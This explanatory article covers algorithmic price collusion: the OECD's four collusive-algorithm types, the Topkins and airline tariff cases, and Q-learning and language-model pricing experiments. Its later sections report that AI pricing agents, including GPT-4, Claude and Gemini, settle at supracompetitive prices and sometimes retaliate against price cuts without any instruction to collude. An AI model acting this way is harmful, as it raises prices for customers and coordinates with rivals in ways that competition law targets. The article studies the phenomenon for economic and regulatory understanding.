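# Algorithmic collusion and the OECD's four types of collusive algorithm

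## What are the OECD's four types of collusive algorithm?

Algorithmic collusion is collusion that pricing software helps competing firms reach or sustain. Many sellers now use software to set prices based on demand, stock and rivals' prices, and it may change a price several times a day. Airlines, hotel booking services and ride-hailing companies do this, and it often benefits customers because prices that move with demand help match supply to busy and quiet periods. Competition authorities worry that software might also keep prices high without the meetings, telephone calls and emails between rivals that cartel cases have traditionally relied on.

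*Algorithms and Collusion* (2017), a background note from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), sorts collusive algorithms into four types, which are monitoring, parallel, signalling and self-learning algorithms. The OECD is an intergovernmental body of mostly rich countries. Antonio Capobianco, Pedro Gonzaga and Anita Nyeső of its Competition Division wrote the note for a roundtable of its Competition Committee in June 2017. It was a discussion paper, not an official position of the member governments. The OECD published a second background note on the subject, *Algorithmic Competition*, in 2023.

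### Collusion, explicit and tacit

Rivals collude when they keep their prices above the competitive level. The competitive price, which economists call the Bertrand-Nash price, is the price at which no firm would gain by changing its own price if the firms competed only once. Where firms sell identical goods at identical cost, the competitive price equals cost, because at any higher price one firm could take every customer by charging slightly less. The monopoly price is the price a single owner of all the firms would charge to maximise their joint profit. Any price above the competitive price is supracompetitive, whatever its cause.

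A firm in a group that charges the monopoly price can always raise its profits for a while by undercutting the others. This is called a deviation, and collusion lasts only if deviating is unprofitable overall. Economists therefore usually speak of collusion only when there is a reward-punishment scheme, in which rivals respond to a deviation by cutting their own prices, so that the deviator loses more later than it gained at first. The OECD divides this into three tasks: firms must settle on a common policy, monitor whether everyone keeps to it, and punish anyone who does not.

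In explicit collusion, firms coordinate by agreement or communication, while in tacit collusion they do so without either. For example, two petrol stations on the same road can see each other's signs. If both owners realise that the other will match a price cut within the hour, neither cuts, and the price may stay high without them ever speaking. Customers pay the same in both cases, but competition law generally forbids the agreement and not the high price itself, on the reasoning that a firm which considers its rivals' likely reactions is only behaving rationally. Some conduct, such as exchanging information, falls in a grey area between the two because it makes coordination easier without amounting to an express agreement. The main concern in the 2017 note was that software would widen this grey area and let firms replace explicit collusion with tacit collusion.

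### The argument from speed

Economists have identified many market features that make collusion more or less likely, and the OECD considered eight of them. It judged that algorithms favour collusion by making prices more transparent and interaction more frequent, and hinder it by speeding up innovation and creating cost differences between firms. It could not tell whether algorithms' effects on the number of firms and barriers to entry would help or hinder collusion, and it took algorithms to have no effect on demand.

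That is an ambiguous tally. What tips it, in their view, is a short piece of mathematics in Annex 1 about transparency and speed. Suppose a firm earns profit at the rate π^M for as long as it colludes. If it deviates it earns a higher rate, π^D, until its rivals have detected the deviation, which takes time T, and responded to it, which takes a further time L. From then on all the firms compete for good and it earns only π^C. Let r be the discount rate, so that one pound of profit t years ahead is worth e^(−rt) pounds today. Adding up the discounted profits over all future time gives π^M/r for the loyal firm. The deviator gets π^D·(1 − e^(−r(T+L)))/r from its spell of undercutting plus π^C·e^(−r(T+L))/r from the competition that follows. Loyalty is at least as profitable when

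π^M ≥ π^D − (π^D − π^C)·e^(−r(T+L))

The right-hand side is a weighted average of the deviation profit, π^D, and the competitive profit, π^C. A slow reaction puts most of the weight on π^D, which makes cheating tempting. As T and L shrink towards zero, the weight moves to π^C, until the condition requires only that colluding be more profitable than competing, which is true by construction.

An example shows how much this matters. Take n equal firms that sell identical products, with no profit under competition. Each colluding firm gets 1/n of the monopoly profit. A deviator who goes a shade below the monopoly price gets practically all of it. The condition then becomes 1/n ≥ 1 − e^(−r(T+L)), or

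T + L ≤ −ln(1 − 1/n)/r

At a discount rate of 10% a year, the longest delay at which collusion still holds is as follows.

| Number of equal firms | Longest time to detect and respond |
|---|---|
| 2 | 6.9 years |
| 10 | 1.05 years |
| 100 | 37 days |
| 1,000 | 3.7 days |

For large n, the limit is roughly ten years divided by the number of firms. If programs detect and respond to a price cut within one second, the condition holds for up to about 300 million firms, so the number of competitors makes almost no difference. Antitrust authorities have traditionally treated that number as one of the best guides to where collusion is likely.

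By the same arithmetic, about 500 firms satisfy the condition even if their managers take a week to notice and answer a price cut, but nobody finds 500 shops holding the monopoly price. The OECD wrote that the conditions for tacit collusion seldom occur outside markets with very few sellers, high transparency and high barriers to entry. Something other than slow reactions must be keeping most markets competitive.

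Part of the answer lies in the assumptions, which the authors called strong. The proof needs perfect transparency as well as instant retaliation, and real markets may offer neither. A seller who grants secret discounts can make T very long however fast the software is, and a fall in sales may come from a rival's price cut or merely from weak demand. (They did expect good software to tell the two apart more reliably than people can, which would avoid needless price wars.)

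Firms also may not reach an equilibrium that they could sustain. In an industry with many sellers, each would rather stay outside the cartel and sell under its "umbrella", slightly below the cartel's high price. If every firm waits for another to start, no cartel forms. Capobianco and Gonzaga (2017), in *Algorithms and Competition*, repeated the point two months after the roundtable and accepted that firms in crowded markets may fail to coordinate whatever software they run. The condition also does not determine which price firms will set. Once reactions are instant, every price between the competitive and the monopoly level satisfies it, and firms with different costs will want different prices. Fast software therefore removes the gain from cheating but does not by itself bring firms to a common price. Most of what is interesting in the four types concerns how firms might reach one.

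The OECD described the four types as roles that algorithms play in collusion and said the list was not exhaustive. One program can fill several roles at once, as the OECD's main example shows.

### Monitoring algorithms

A monitoring algorithm collects rivals' prices, looks for deviations from an agreed price and can be set up to retaliate at once. The OECD thought that collecting the data might be the hardest step. Public prices may be scattered over many websites in many formats, so software has to copy them automatically ("scraping") and put them into a form that a pricing program can use. Price comparison sites already do this. For offline markets, the OECD cited a 2008 prototype by Dong and colleagues that used volunteers' mobile phone cameras to read petrol prices from roadside boards. On 52 test images, it found the price board 92.3% of the time and read the prices correctly in 87.7%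 of cases.

Watching rivals is ordinary commercial practice. About half of the respondents to the European Commission's inquiry into e-commerce tracked competitors' online prices, the Commission told the roundtable, according to the OECD's *Executive Summary of the Roundtable on Algorithms and Collusion* (2018). A tracker becomes an instrument of collusion through the rule attached to it. The OECD described a trigger strategy, in which a firm charges the agreed price for as long as every rival does and starts a price war as soon as one does not. If all the firms know that the punishment is certain and immediate, none has a reason to provoke it, so price wars should hardly ever occur. The OECD expected exceptions only through error, and quoted an account of a malfunctioning price-matching program that had vendors offering large televisions for pennies.

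This also makes the scheme hard for outsiders to detect, because the threat works without ever being carried out. But people still have to choose the price and agree on it, so the scheme is an ordinary conspiracy that uses software for enforcement. The OECD paper concluded that traditional antitrust tools could deal with it.

### Parallel algorithms

A cartel has to renegotiate whenever costs or demand change, and each new meeting or email is another chance of being caught. Parallel algorithms remove the need to renegotiate because they move all the firms' prices together as the market changes. The OECD lists several ways to do this: rivals can share a pricing algorithm, buy their algorithms from the same supplier, or program their software to follow a market leader.

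The OECD had a criminal case as an example of the first of these. David Topkins was a director at a company, identified in court papers only as Company A, that sold posters on Amazon Marketplace. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's charge, *United States of America v. David Topkins* (2015), Company A and its competitors used ordinary commercial repricing software, which gathers rivals' prices for a product and applies the rules the seller has entered. Between September 2013 and about January 2014, Topkins and people at other poster firms discussed prices and agreed to fix them for certain posters. They then agreed to adopt specific pricing algorithms for those posters, and Topkins wrote code that instructed his company's software to price accordingly. Afterwards the sellers exchanged price and sales information to check that the algorithms were working and that everyone was keeping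 to the agreement.

The Topkins case was small but important as a precedent. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Plea Agreement* (2015) puts the affected sales at $575,000, and prosecutors agreed to recommend a fine of $20,000, the lowest in the applicable range. In *Former E-Commerce Executive Charged with Price Fixing*, the department announced the case as its first criminal prosecution of a conspiracy aimed specifically at e-commerce. Its *E-Commerce Exec and Online Retailer Charged with Price Fixing Wall Posters* records that Daniel Aston and his Birmingham company, Trod Ltd, were also indicted over Amazon poster prices in the same months. In 2017 the OECD knew of no other case of algorithmic collusion that had ended in criminal prosecution.

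Topkins is weak evidence for their larger worry because none of the collusion was tacit. People negotiated the agreement, and the software carried it out and helped to police it, so the case belongs under monitoring as much as under parallel pricing.

The other two routes require less from the humans. If competitors buy their pricing software from one supplier, they may end up with the same or nearly the same pricing rules, whether or not they meant to. Lawyers call coordination through a common third party "hub and spoke". In this scenario, the supplier is the hub and the competitors are the spokes. The 2017 note took the scenario from the law professors Ariel Ezrachi and Maurice Stucke, whose paper *Algorithmic Collusion* (2017) was also submitted to the roundtable. The note cited no actual case of it.

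Firms can follow a leader without a common supplier or any contact with each other. Suppose the products are close substitutes and every other firm's software copies the leader's price within moments. Because the followers match every change, the leader wins no customers by cutting its price and loses none to them by raising it. The leader in effect sets the price for the whole market, and its most profitable choice is at or near the monopoly price. The leader only has to notice that it is being copied. Capobianco and Gonzaga thought that this arrangement "would hardly amount to an antitrust violation in any jurisdiction in the world". It seems to me the simplest mechanism in the typology, and it requires no artificial intelligence.

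The OECD compared such copying with tit-for-tat, a strategy from game theory. In the iterated prisoner's dilemma, two players repeatedly choose whether to cooperate. Each earns more in any single round by refusing, yet both do better if both cooperate throughout. Tit-for-tat cooperates first and then repeats the other player's last move. It won the computer tournament that Robert Axelrod described in 1984, although the entrants had not coordinated their programs beforehand.

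### Signalling algorithms

Leader-follower pricing works best where products are alike. Where firms differ in size, costs and products, there is no obvious price to settle on, so one firm has to propose one. It can do that lawfully by raising its own price and hoping that the others follow, but it loses customers until they do, so each firm has a reason to let another go first.

Software could let a firm propose a price rise at almost no cost. The OECD suggested that a firm could raise its price for a few moments in the middle of the night, when no customer is buying but rivals' programs can detect the change, or publish data that contains a coded message. It outlined a general procedure in which each firm's program repeatedly sends offers and reads the others' offers. When all the offers match, the programs set that price and keep it until a new round of bargaining succeeds.

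Their example came from the airline industry of around 1990. US airlines sent their fares at least once every working day to the Airline Tariff Publishing Company (ATP), a clearinghouse they owned, which passed the data on to travel agents' reservation systems and back to the airlines. A fare could carry footnote codes and a "first ticket date", the future day it was due to go on sale. The U.S. Department of Justice's *United States v. Airline Tariff Publishing Company, et al* (1994) explains how airlines used these fields to bargain over fares. An airline would file a higher fare with a first ticket date some weeks off. Rivals that favored the increase filed the same one with the same date, and the others filed a counterproposal. The airlines could postpone the date repeatedly while they bargained, and they lost no sales by proposing a higher fare because nobody could buy a ticket at that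 fare yet.

Airlines also punished each other through the same channel. In April 1989 American Airlines offered discounts on a few daily flights between Dallas and Chicago, and Delta extended them to all of its flights on the route. American matched Delta, but with a last ticket date only days away. It also refiled its own discount for two flights only, to start later. Finally, it filed the same low fares between Dallas and Atlanta, two of Delta's hubs, with the same footnote code and end date. A Delta employee noted an "obvious retaliation". Delta restricted its discount to two flights, American withdrew the Atlanta fares, and the price of a return ticket between Dallas and Chicago rose by as much as $138 for many travellers. Travel agents could not have followed the exchange, because their screens showed one market at a time and left out the footnote codes.

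The department sued eight airlines and ATP in December 1992 and said that it had identified more than fifty such agreements. An economic expert estimated that a single agreement cost consumers at least $11 million in just 29 of the 400 markets it affected. These are the government's claims, and the defendants settled without a trial and without admitting anything. They agreed to stop using first ticket dates and most other ways of announcing fares in advance. The remedy seems to have achieved little. Miller (2010), in *Did the Airline Tariff Publishing Case Reduce Collusion?*, compared markets that the case was more and less likely to affect, and found that prices fell during the investigation but rose again after the settlement.

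The case fits the signalling type imperfectly, because airline staff wrote the messages and read the replies, while computers sorted the filings and displayed the patterns. It is also not clearly tacit collusion. The OECD presented it as collusion without explicit communication, but the U.S. Department of Justice called the same filings an "electronic dialogue" that had produced illegal agreements. The case shows that rivals can negotiate in detail through price data alone, but not whether programs would do so without people to write the messages.

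### Self-learning algorithms

In the first three types, someone intends the high price and designs the software, or at least its rules, to produce it. A self-learning algorithm is given a goal, such as profit, and learns by trial and error which prices serve it. The OECD feared that several such programs, each adapting to the others, could reach the monopoly price without being told to. People would still choose to install the software and set its goal, but they would not need to talk to competitors, send signals or even know that collusion was taking place. Collusion would be especially hard to notice if the program used deep learning, because its many-layered calculations do not reveal which facts led to a given price. The OECD called the result "virtual collusion".

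The goal a company gives its program matters here. Capobianco and Gonzaga mention a program that maximises the firms' joint profits, for example by taking into account how its prices affect competitors' earnings. A company that sets this goal has asked for collusion, no matter how sophisticated the program's learning is. The harder case is a program designed to maximise only its owner's profit that still arrives at a collusive price.

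In 2017 there was little evidence that self-learning algorithms could learn to collude. The OECD cited a 2004 simulation by Hingston and Kendall, in which players that learned quickly did better at the iterated prisoner's dilemma than players that could not adapt. It also cited a 2012 program by Agrawal and Jaiswal, a final project for a Stanford machine-learning course, that outperformed tit-for-tat at the same game. Neither result carries over directly to pricing. A player can do well at the prisoner's dilemma without cooperating. The game also offers only two moves, one of them cooperation by definition, while a seller chooses among many prices, often against several rivals, and has to discover both that a high price is worth holding and that undercutting will bring retaliation.

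The OECD wrote that it was "still not clear" how machine learning might reach a collusive outcome, and it had no example from a real market. Its claim that fast-learning algorithms would probably reach collusion through high-speed trial and error was a conjecture. Economists could at least test it in simulated markets, as Calvano and colleagues did in 2020 with programs that learned to set prices by trial and error.

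## Do self-learning pricing programs collude in simulation?

*Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020) gave the first detailed demonstration of the OECD's self-learning type of collusive algorithm. Each program in the simulated market was designed to maximize only its own profit, yet prices settled well above the competitive level.

Learning programs had already raised prices by restricting output in a 2008 simulation by the computer scientists Waltman and Kaymak. But the programs restricted output even more when they had no memory of past actions, and without memory a firm cannot punish a rival for undercutting. Their high prices may simply have been a failure to learn. Calvano and colleagues therefore examined the strategies behind the prices and concluded that their own programs had learned a reward-punishment scheme, though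 economists still dispute this.

### How the programs learn

Two firms sell similar but not identical products, and each unit costs 1 to make. Customers can buy either product or neither, and more of them choose a product as it becomes cheaper. The competitive price in this market is 1.473 and the monopoly price is 1.925. In every period, each firm simultaneously picks one of 15 evenly spaced prices, ranging from slightly below the competitive price to slightly above the monopoly price.

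Each firm uses Q-learning, a trial-and-error method that keeps a table of estimates. The program remembers only the two prices from the previous period, so there are 15 × 15 = 225 situations it can be in. For each situation the table has 15 cells, one for each price the program could charge next, which makes 3,375 cells in all. The number in a cell, called Q, estimates the total present and future profit from charging that price in that situation. After each period the program updates only the cell it has just used:

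Q_new = (1 − α)·Q_old + α·(profit + δ·best next Q)

The learning rate, α, is the weight given to the latest experience. The discount factor, δ, is the value today of one unit of profit in the next period. "Best next Q" is the highest estimate in the situation the program has now reached.

Suppose α is 0.15, δ is 0.95 and the cell holds 6.0. The program charges the price and earns 0.32, and the highest estimate in the new situation is 6.2. The implied value is 0.32 + 0.95 × 6.2 = 6.21, so the new entry is 0.85 × 6.0 + 0.15 × 6.21, or about 6.03. Future profits affect the entry only through the term 0.95 × 6.2. If undercutting leads to situations in which the rival also charges little, the low estimates there will gradually pull down the estimate for undercutting. A program could therefore learn that undercutting does not pay, although the rule contains nothing about rivals or punishment.

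Each program sometimes picks a price at random, because it would learn little about the other prices if it always charged the one with the highest estimate. The probability of a random pick in period t is e^(−βt). In the version the authors studied most closely, α is 0.15 and β is 0.000004. Every choice is random at first, about 14% are random after 500,000 periods, and about 2% after a million. A session ended once each program's preferred price in every situation had stayed the same for 100,000 consecutive periods. The authors ran 1,000 sessions for each of 10,000 combinations of α and β.

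### High prices and price wars

The authors measured the result by the profit gain, Δ, which is the share of the gap between competitive and monopoly profit that the firms capture:

Δ = (average profit − competitive profit) / (monopoly profit − competitive profit)

Each firm earns about 0.223 per period if both charge the competitive price and about 0.337 if both charge the monopoly price. A Δ of 0.85 therefore means a profit of about 0.320.

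Average Δ lay between 70% and 90% for every combination of settings. In the version studied most closely, it was 85% with two firms, 64% with three and 56% with four. Giving the firms different costs had little effect, and Δ was still 71% when one firm's cost was a quarter of the other's. Collusion weakened most when one competitor entered and left the market at random, which brought Δ below 60%.

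To find out what kept prices high, researchers forced one program in each trained pair they tested to undercut the other for a single period. Where both had settled at a price of 1.78, the rival cut its price to about 1.54 in response, whatever the size of the undercut. The program forced to undercut then priced just above its rival, and both prices rose gradually to their earlier level, usually within five to seven periods. The undercut was unprofitable in more than 95% of cases and typically reduced the program's discounted profit by 3–4%.

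Two other results fit the idea of punishment. After a small undercut, both prices dropped further before they recovered, which is hard to explain if they were simply drifting back to their resting point. High prices also largely disappeared when punishment could not work. Programs with no memory priced almost competitively. Lowering δ to 0.35, so that future losses hardly mattered, reduced Δ to 16%, and the coarse price grid alone could account for about 12 points of that. Lowering δ further raised Δ slightly, contrary to theory. The authors suspected that changing δ also changes how fast the programs learn, so this comparison does not perfectly isolate the effect of patience.

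Calvano and colleagues then checked whether each program's strategy was the best reply to the other's. At the prices the programs actually charged, both strategies were best replies in about half of the sessions, and the average shortfall was only 0.2%. The programs did worse in situations they rarely reached. Even so, the researchers concluded that a trained pair left "very little scope for exploiting the algorithms", however clever the opponent.

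### Slow learning and new partners

The programs needed about 850,000 periods to settle with α and β at the middle of their ranges. That is 97 years if prices change every hour and eight years if every five minutes. Prices begin to rise long before then, and a firm could train its program in a simulation before using it.

But training carries over poorly to a new competitor. When trained programs faced partners from other sessions, Δ fell from 85% to about 20%. The new pairs then recovered almost to the original level in less than a tenth of the original learning time. Training in advance would therefore shorten learning with a new competitor but not eliminate it.

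More advanced programs learn faster. Frick (2026), in *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing*, used "soft actor-critic" programs in the same market. Their neural networks apply what they learn about one price to nearby prices, whereas Q-learning updates one cell at a time. The programs needed about 50,000 periods, or nearly six years of hourly prices. But collusion was much weaker, with an average profit gain of about 30%, which is less than two firms would earn by picking prices at random from the same range.

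A one-period undercut was unprofitable in 36% of Frick's tests. In those tests, the rival responded with a brief price cut, and both prices then rose gradually. This pattern is better evidence that the programs learned to punish than the 36% share is, because the share was already 41% after only 10,000 periods, when prices were still close to competitive.

### Genuine or spurious collusion

Learning programs can also reach high prices when punishment is impossible. In *The Impact of AI Design on Pricing*, Asker, Fershtman and Pakes (2023) simulated two firms selling identical goods, which cost them 2 each, to customers willing to pay up to 10. The programs gave no weight to future profits, so no threat of a later price war could affect them. The median price still settled at 8.39, and all 1,000 runs ended above the competitive price of about 2.

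The cause was the way the programs explored. They began with very high estimates for every price, so each price they tried earned less than expected and they moved on to another. A program that tried a good price while its rival happened to charge less sold nothing, and it lowered its estimate for that price. Eventually both firms charged the same high price and shared the customers. This earned them more than their estimates for any other price, so the programs stopped trying others. In one run they stopped at 8.89, where a slight undercut would have nearly doubled a firm's profit. When the programs also calculated what every other price would have earned, they reached the competitive price in about 100 periods.

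Banchio and Mantegazza (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence and Spontaneous Collusion*, described a similar trap mathematically. Their programs have no memory and play the prisoner's dilemma, which we can think of as a choice between a high and a low price. The trap works as follows:

1. While both programs charge the high price, each forms a good estimate of what it earns.
2. Occasional experiments show that undercutting earns even more, so one program switches to the low price and the other soon follows.
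3. Now that both charge the low price, it earns less and its estimate falls. The programs rarely try the high price, so its estimate still reflects the time when both were charging it.
4. Both programs return to the high price at nearly the same time, and the cycle starts again.

The paper calls this "spontaneous coupling" because the two programs make matching errors without communicating. It disappears if a program updates its estimates for all actions at the same speed.

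Abada and Lambin (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence*, simulated traders who bought and sold a storable good, with battery operators as the main application. They reached a similar conclusion, that apparent collusion could come from too little exploration rather than from very sophisticated programs.

*Algorithmic Collusion: Genuine or Spurious?* (2023) is a reply by the team that ran the 2020 experiment. It defines collusion as genuine when a program keeps its price high because undercutting would bring retaliation, and as spurious when the program misses a chance to earn more. The team compared the two ways of exploring in a market like the one Asker and colleagues had used, but with a cost of 1 and a monopoly price of 2. Programs without memory settled far above cost if they started with high estimates. If they explored at random, as in 2020, they settled at about 1.07, the lowest available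 price above cost.

Calvano and colleagues then gave the programs a memory of one period. Programs that explored at random priced competitively when they gave little weight to future profits, and earned more than 80% of monopoly profit when they gave future profits a lot of weight. Programs that started with high estimates charged high prices in both cases. This is good evidence that the trap in the Asker simulations does not explain the 2020 results.

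Asker and colleagues concluded that a significant part of the gap between actual and competitive prices had nothing to do with punishment. They compared programs that remembered past prices and valued future profit with programs that could not respond to past prices. They also found that random exploration lowered prices only a little in their simulations.

### The 2026 audit

The most direct test of the 2020 interpretation is an audit by Lopes de Moraes and De Losso, *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence* (2026). They trained 1,024 pairs of Q-learning programs in the 2020 market for two million periods each, then switched learning off so the strategies could not change.

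Prices were still high, on average 67% of the way from the competitive to the monopoly price. This collusion index measures prices, whereas Δ measures profit. If both firms charge a price two-thirds of the way up, Δ is about 0.87, which agrees well with the 85% reported in 2020. The price wars still occurred too. On average, a one-period undercut gained the cheater 0.035 at first and lost it 0.208 afterwards, and it was unprofitable in 92% of pairs.

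The audit then forced one program to *raise* its price to the monopoly level. In 960 of the 1,024 pairs, the rival cut its own price, as it had in response to an undercut, and both prices later returned to their earlier levels. This is strange behaviour for a scheme meant to discourage undercutting. Epivent and Lambin had already found the same response. Calvano and colleagues called it "puzzling" in 2023, but noted that some textbook punishment strategies respond to any departure from the agreed price, including an increase. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso accept that this result alone does not rule out a punishment scheme.

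The return to high prices is also weaker evidence than it appears. In 914 of the pairs, prices ended up in the same place from all 225 possible situations. Calvano and colleagues had reported this for 92% of their sessions and interpreted it as the programs restarting cooperation. But if prices return after any disturbance, their return after an undercut does not show that the programs recognised cheating and forgave it.

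Deterrence depends most on whether any deviation is profitable. If a rival's strategy is held fixed, a computer can calculate the most profitable response exactly. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso found that switching to this response raised discounted profit by 17.5% on average. Only 124 of the 2,048 programs were already playing the best response to their rival, and both programs were doing so in only one pair.

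This seems to contradict the 2020 finding that about half of sessions were in equilibrium. According to the audit, the 2020 check changed one price at a time, on the assumption that the program would then return to its learned strategy. A program has had little practice away from its usual prices, so it may play poorly after a departure and make the departure look unprofitable. A better player could depart from the usual price and then keep choosing well, perhaps by undercutting again. A strategy can therefore pass the 2020 check and still earn less than a planned series of prices would.

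The 2020 article partly supports this reading. It describes solving "a system of linear equations", and the equations are linear only if the program's later choices are fixed in advance. But it also says the calculation gives the best responses to the rival's strategy, which would be the stronger test. If Calvano and colleagues did run the stronger test, the two studies conflict, and differences in training would have to explain the conflict. The audit's main runs had a fixed length and restarted from random prices every 10,000 steps. When Lopes de Moraes and De Losso retrained five pairs under the 2020 rules, the best deviation still gained 10.4% on average. Five pairs is a small sample, but that gain is much larger than a shortfall of 0.2%.

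The audit also matched frozen programs from different runs against each other, and the collusion index fell from 0.669 to 0.134. If both firms charged the average price, an index of 0.134 would correspond to a Δ of about 0.2, which is where the re-matched pairs in the 2020 experiment began before they learned to coordinate again. Both experiments indicate that a program does not carry a general collusive strategy from one competitor to the next. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso think this is because exploration fades, so the programs mostly revisit the situations around their usual prices and leave the rest of the table almost untrained.

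Calvano and colleagues showed that programs with no instruction to collude can reach high prices and respond to a brief undercut in a way that makes undercutting unprofitable. These prices depend on memory and patience, which is evidence that the response matters. However, the audit shows that the response does not deter a well-planned deviation. If collusion requires that no deviation is profitable, almost none of the audited pairs were colluding. Their prices stayed high because neither program had found the more profitable strategy. Customers would pay the same either way, but the high price is less secure without collusion because a firm could earn more by replacing its program with a better one.

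In *Artificial Collusion*, Den Boer, Meylahn and Schinkel (2026) similarly object to treating Q-learning as a practical threat. They find that it learns collusive equilibria too slowly to matter to a firm's objective, and that the first alternative pricing rule they tried outperformed it. They also argue that firms would probably need an explicit cartel agreement to arrange the simulated conditions, in which competitors commit to the same program with the same settings and start it at the same moment. That argument is weaker where competitors already buy their software from one supplier.

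## Is there evidence from language models and real markets?

Q-learning programs learn slowly, and in most of the experiments every seller ran the same program. Real sellers are unlikely to wait that long or to all choose the same program. Large language models, the text-generating programs behind services such as ChatGPT, remove the wait, because a seller can ask one for a price without first training it on the market.

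### Language models as sellers

Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, placed two language models in the market that Calvano and colleagues had built for Q-learning. The competitive price in that market is about 1.47 and the monopoly price is about 1.92. They ran the main experiment with OpenAI's GPT-4 and added newer results in a 2026 version of the paper.

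In every period, each model receives a text prompt that gives the cost per unit, a price above which no customer would buy, and an instruction to maximize long-run profit. The prompt also includes both firms' prices for the last 100 periods, the model's own sales and profits, and the notes it wrote for itself in the previous period. The model then writes new notes and chooses a price. The prompt does not mention collusion or retaliation, and the models cannot send each other messages.

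The model's weights don't change during a run. It learns about the market only from the text it reads, so it can react to its competitor from the first few periods. A run lasts 300 periods, which is less than two weeks if prices change every hour. Q-learning would need decades at that rate. Fish and colleagues report that Delta, Virgin Atlantic and Xianyu, a Chinese marketplace for second-hand goods, already use generative AI in pricing.

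Small changes to the prompt had large effects on prices. One version repeated that profit was the goal and instructed the model to avoid anything that would "undermine profitability". The other encouraged risky experiments and included the fact that charging less than a competitor usually increases sales. Prices ended above the competitive level with both versions. They averaged 1.69 over the last 50 periods with the second, and were much higher with the first, sometimes above the monopoly price. When the researchers asked, models with either prompt answered every time that undercutting increases sales, so they did not need the prompt to include that fact.

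When Fish and colleagues told the models to prefer earlier profits to later ones, which should weaken collusion, the average price was still 1.69. A newer model, GPT-5.2, charged 1.79 on average when given the prompt that stressed profit, and the reported profits imply a profit gain of about 43%. GPT-4 had earned close to the monopoly profit with the same prompt, so the more capable model colluded less, but it was still far from competitive.

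Some of the models' notes contain warnings about starting a price war, which may help explain the high prices. To test this, the researchers returned to earlier points in the runs, replaced a model's notes with a sentence about avoiding price wars, and had it set a price again. Its price rose by 0.039 on average, while sentences about undercutting lowered it by 0.038. The notes therefore influence the price, but these effects are small compared with the gap of about 0.22 between the competitive price and 1.69.

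There is less evidence that the models punish each other. With the prompt that stressed profit, a model responded to a competitor's price cut of 0.10 by cutting its own price by about 0.01 on average, and this response then faded. With the other prompt, the average response was about 0.002. Fish and colleagues consider this consistent with a reward-punishment scheme, but the response seems too weak to deter price cuts. If both firms charge 1.80, the demand formula implies that a firm cutting to 1.70 for one period gains about 0.028 and then loses only about 0.011 from the average response. An average can hide occasional severe reactions, but the Q-learning programs reacted far more strongly.

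### Different companies' models in one market

Competing sellers may buy software built on different language models. Lee (2026), in *Who Leads and Who Collects*, tested this with four sellers and inexpensive versions of Anthropic's Claude, Google's Gemini, OpenAI's GPT and DeepSeek. Lee set each model to do as little reasoning as its provider allowed. The market used the same demand formula as before, but with four sellers the competitive price is 1.33 and the monopoly price is 2.05. Each combination of models ran 20 times, for 200 periods each time.

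| Sellers | Profit gain | Average price |
|---|---|---|
| Four Claude | 79% | 1.91 |
| Four Gemini | 72% | 2.29 |
| Four DeepSeek | 24% | 1.51 |
| Four GPT | −15% | 2.62 |
| Two Gemini, two Claude | 92% | 2.08 |
| Two Gemini, two DeepSeek | 73% | 1.82 |
| Two Gemini, two GPT | 35% | 2.06 |
| Two Claude, two DeepSeek | 33% | 1.56 |
| Two Claude, two GPT | −4% | 1.55 |
| Two GPT, two DeepSeek | −11% | 1.55 |
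| One of each | 2% | 1.41 |

In most runs, the four GPT sellers charged so much more than the monopoly price that many customers bought nothing, which was worse for both the firms and the customers. Their negative figure therefore does not mean that they competed hard.

Mixing models did not reliably prevent high prices. The average profit gain was 31% in mixed markets and 40% in uniform ones, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The outcome depended more on which models were present. Gemini opened at 3.00 in every run and Claude at 2.50, both well above the monopoly price. Prices then fell for about 30 periods, after which Gemini and Claude barely changed them. Because Gemini started highest, markets with Gemini tended to settle at higher prices. But the estimates for particular combinations are uncertain, and none remained statistically significant in Lee's main test after correcting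 for the number of comparisons.

The models that kept prices high did not profit the most. When Gemini and DeepSeek shared a market, Gemini charged 1.85 on average and DeepSeek 1.79. Because of that six-cent difference, the DeepSeek sellers had a profit gain of 87%, compared with 59% for the Gemini sellers. Across all the pairings, DeepSeek earned the most, followed by Claude, Gemini and GPT.

After the first 30 periods, Gemini answered a new undercut by cutting its own price only 22% of the time, and Claude did so 18% of the time. If three firms charge the monopoly price, the fourth can raise its profit from 0.20 to 0.34 by cutting its price to 1.50. The high prices in Lee's experiment therefore seem to come less from a reward-punishment scheme than from sellers that stopped searching for a better price. Stronger models with more time to reason might keep searching, but the experiment did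 not test them.

### High prices without threats

Much simpler software can also lead to prices above the competitive level. Many firms use their own records to estimate how sales depend on price, charge the price that looks most profitable, and update the estimate as new sales come in. *Misspecified Estimate-then-Optimize Leads to Supra-Competitive Prices* (Baek, Farias and Wu, 2026) analyses what happens when every firm does this and leaves its competitors' prices out of the calculation.

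Consider two firms with no production costs. Each sells

96 − 10 × (own price) + 4 × (rival's price)

units per period. The competitive price is 6 and the monopoly price is 8. Each firm sees only its own prices and sales, and fits a straight line to them.

1. Both firms have charged prices around 6 and sold about 60 units each. If their prices varied independently, each firm sees that it lost about 10 sales for every increase of 1. Its line is 120 − 10 × price, and the most profitable price on that line is 6, so both firms stay at the competitive price.
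2. Suppose instead that their prices rose and fell together. Each firm sold 66 units when both charged 5 and 54 when both charged 7. It appears to lose only 6 sales for every increase of 1, because each time the rival's increase sent it 4 customers.
3. The firm's line is now 96 − 6 × price, and the most profitable price on it is 8.
4. The rival makes the same mistake and also charges 8. Each firm sells 48 units, exactly as its line predicted, so the new data do not reveal the error.

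Both firms now charge the monopoly price. Either could raise its revenue from 384 to about 410 by cutting its price to 6.40, but each estimates that a cut would lose money, so the price stays high without any threat of retaliation. In general, if the rival's price moves by ρ when the firm's own price moves by 1, the firm estimates that raising its price by 1 loses it 10 − 4ρ sales, when it actually loses 10.

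In the model, each firm starts by charging random prices that are independent of its rivals' prices, but the firms' prices can still come to move together. Suppose both firms have tried prices around 5. Each estimates that it should charge more, so they raise their prices at about the same time. Their records now contain a period when both prices were low and a period when both were higher, which makes price increases look less costly. Baek and colleagues proved that this correlation persists if the firms' initial prices are similar and on the same side of the competitive price.

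They also calculated the final price for firms with the same average starting price, little initial randomness and a long time to adjust. Firms that start below the competitive price or above the monopoly price end at the monopoly price. If they start in between, they stay there. In the example, firms that start around 5 end at 8, and firms that start around 7 stay at that price. High prices also appeared in simulations based on the Greater Boston rental market, where demand is more complicated than a straight line.

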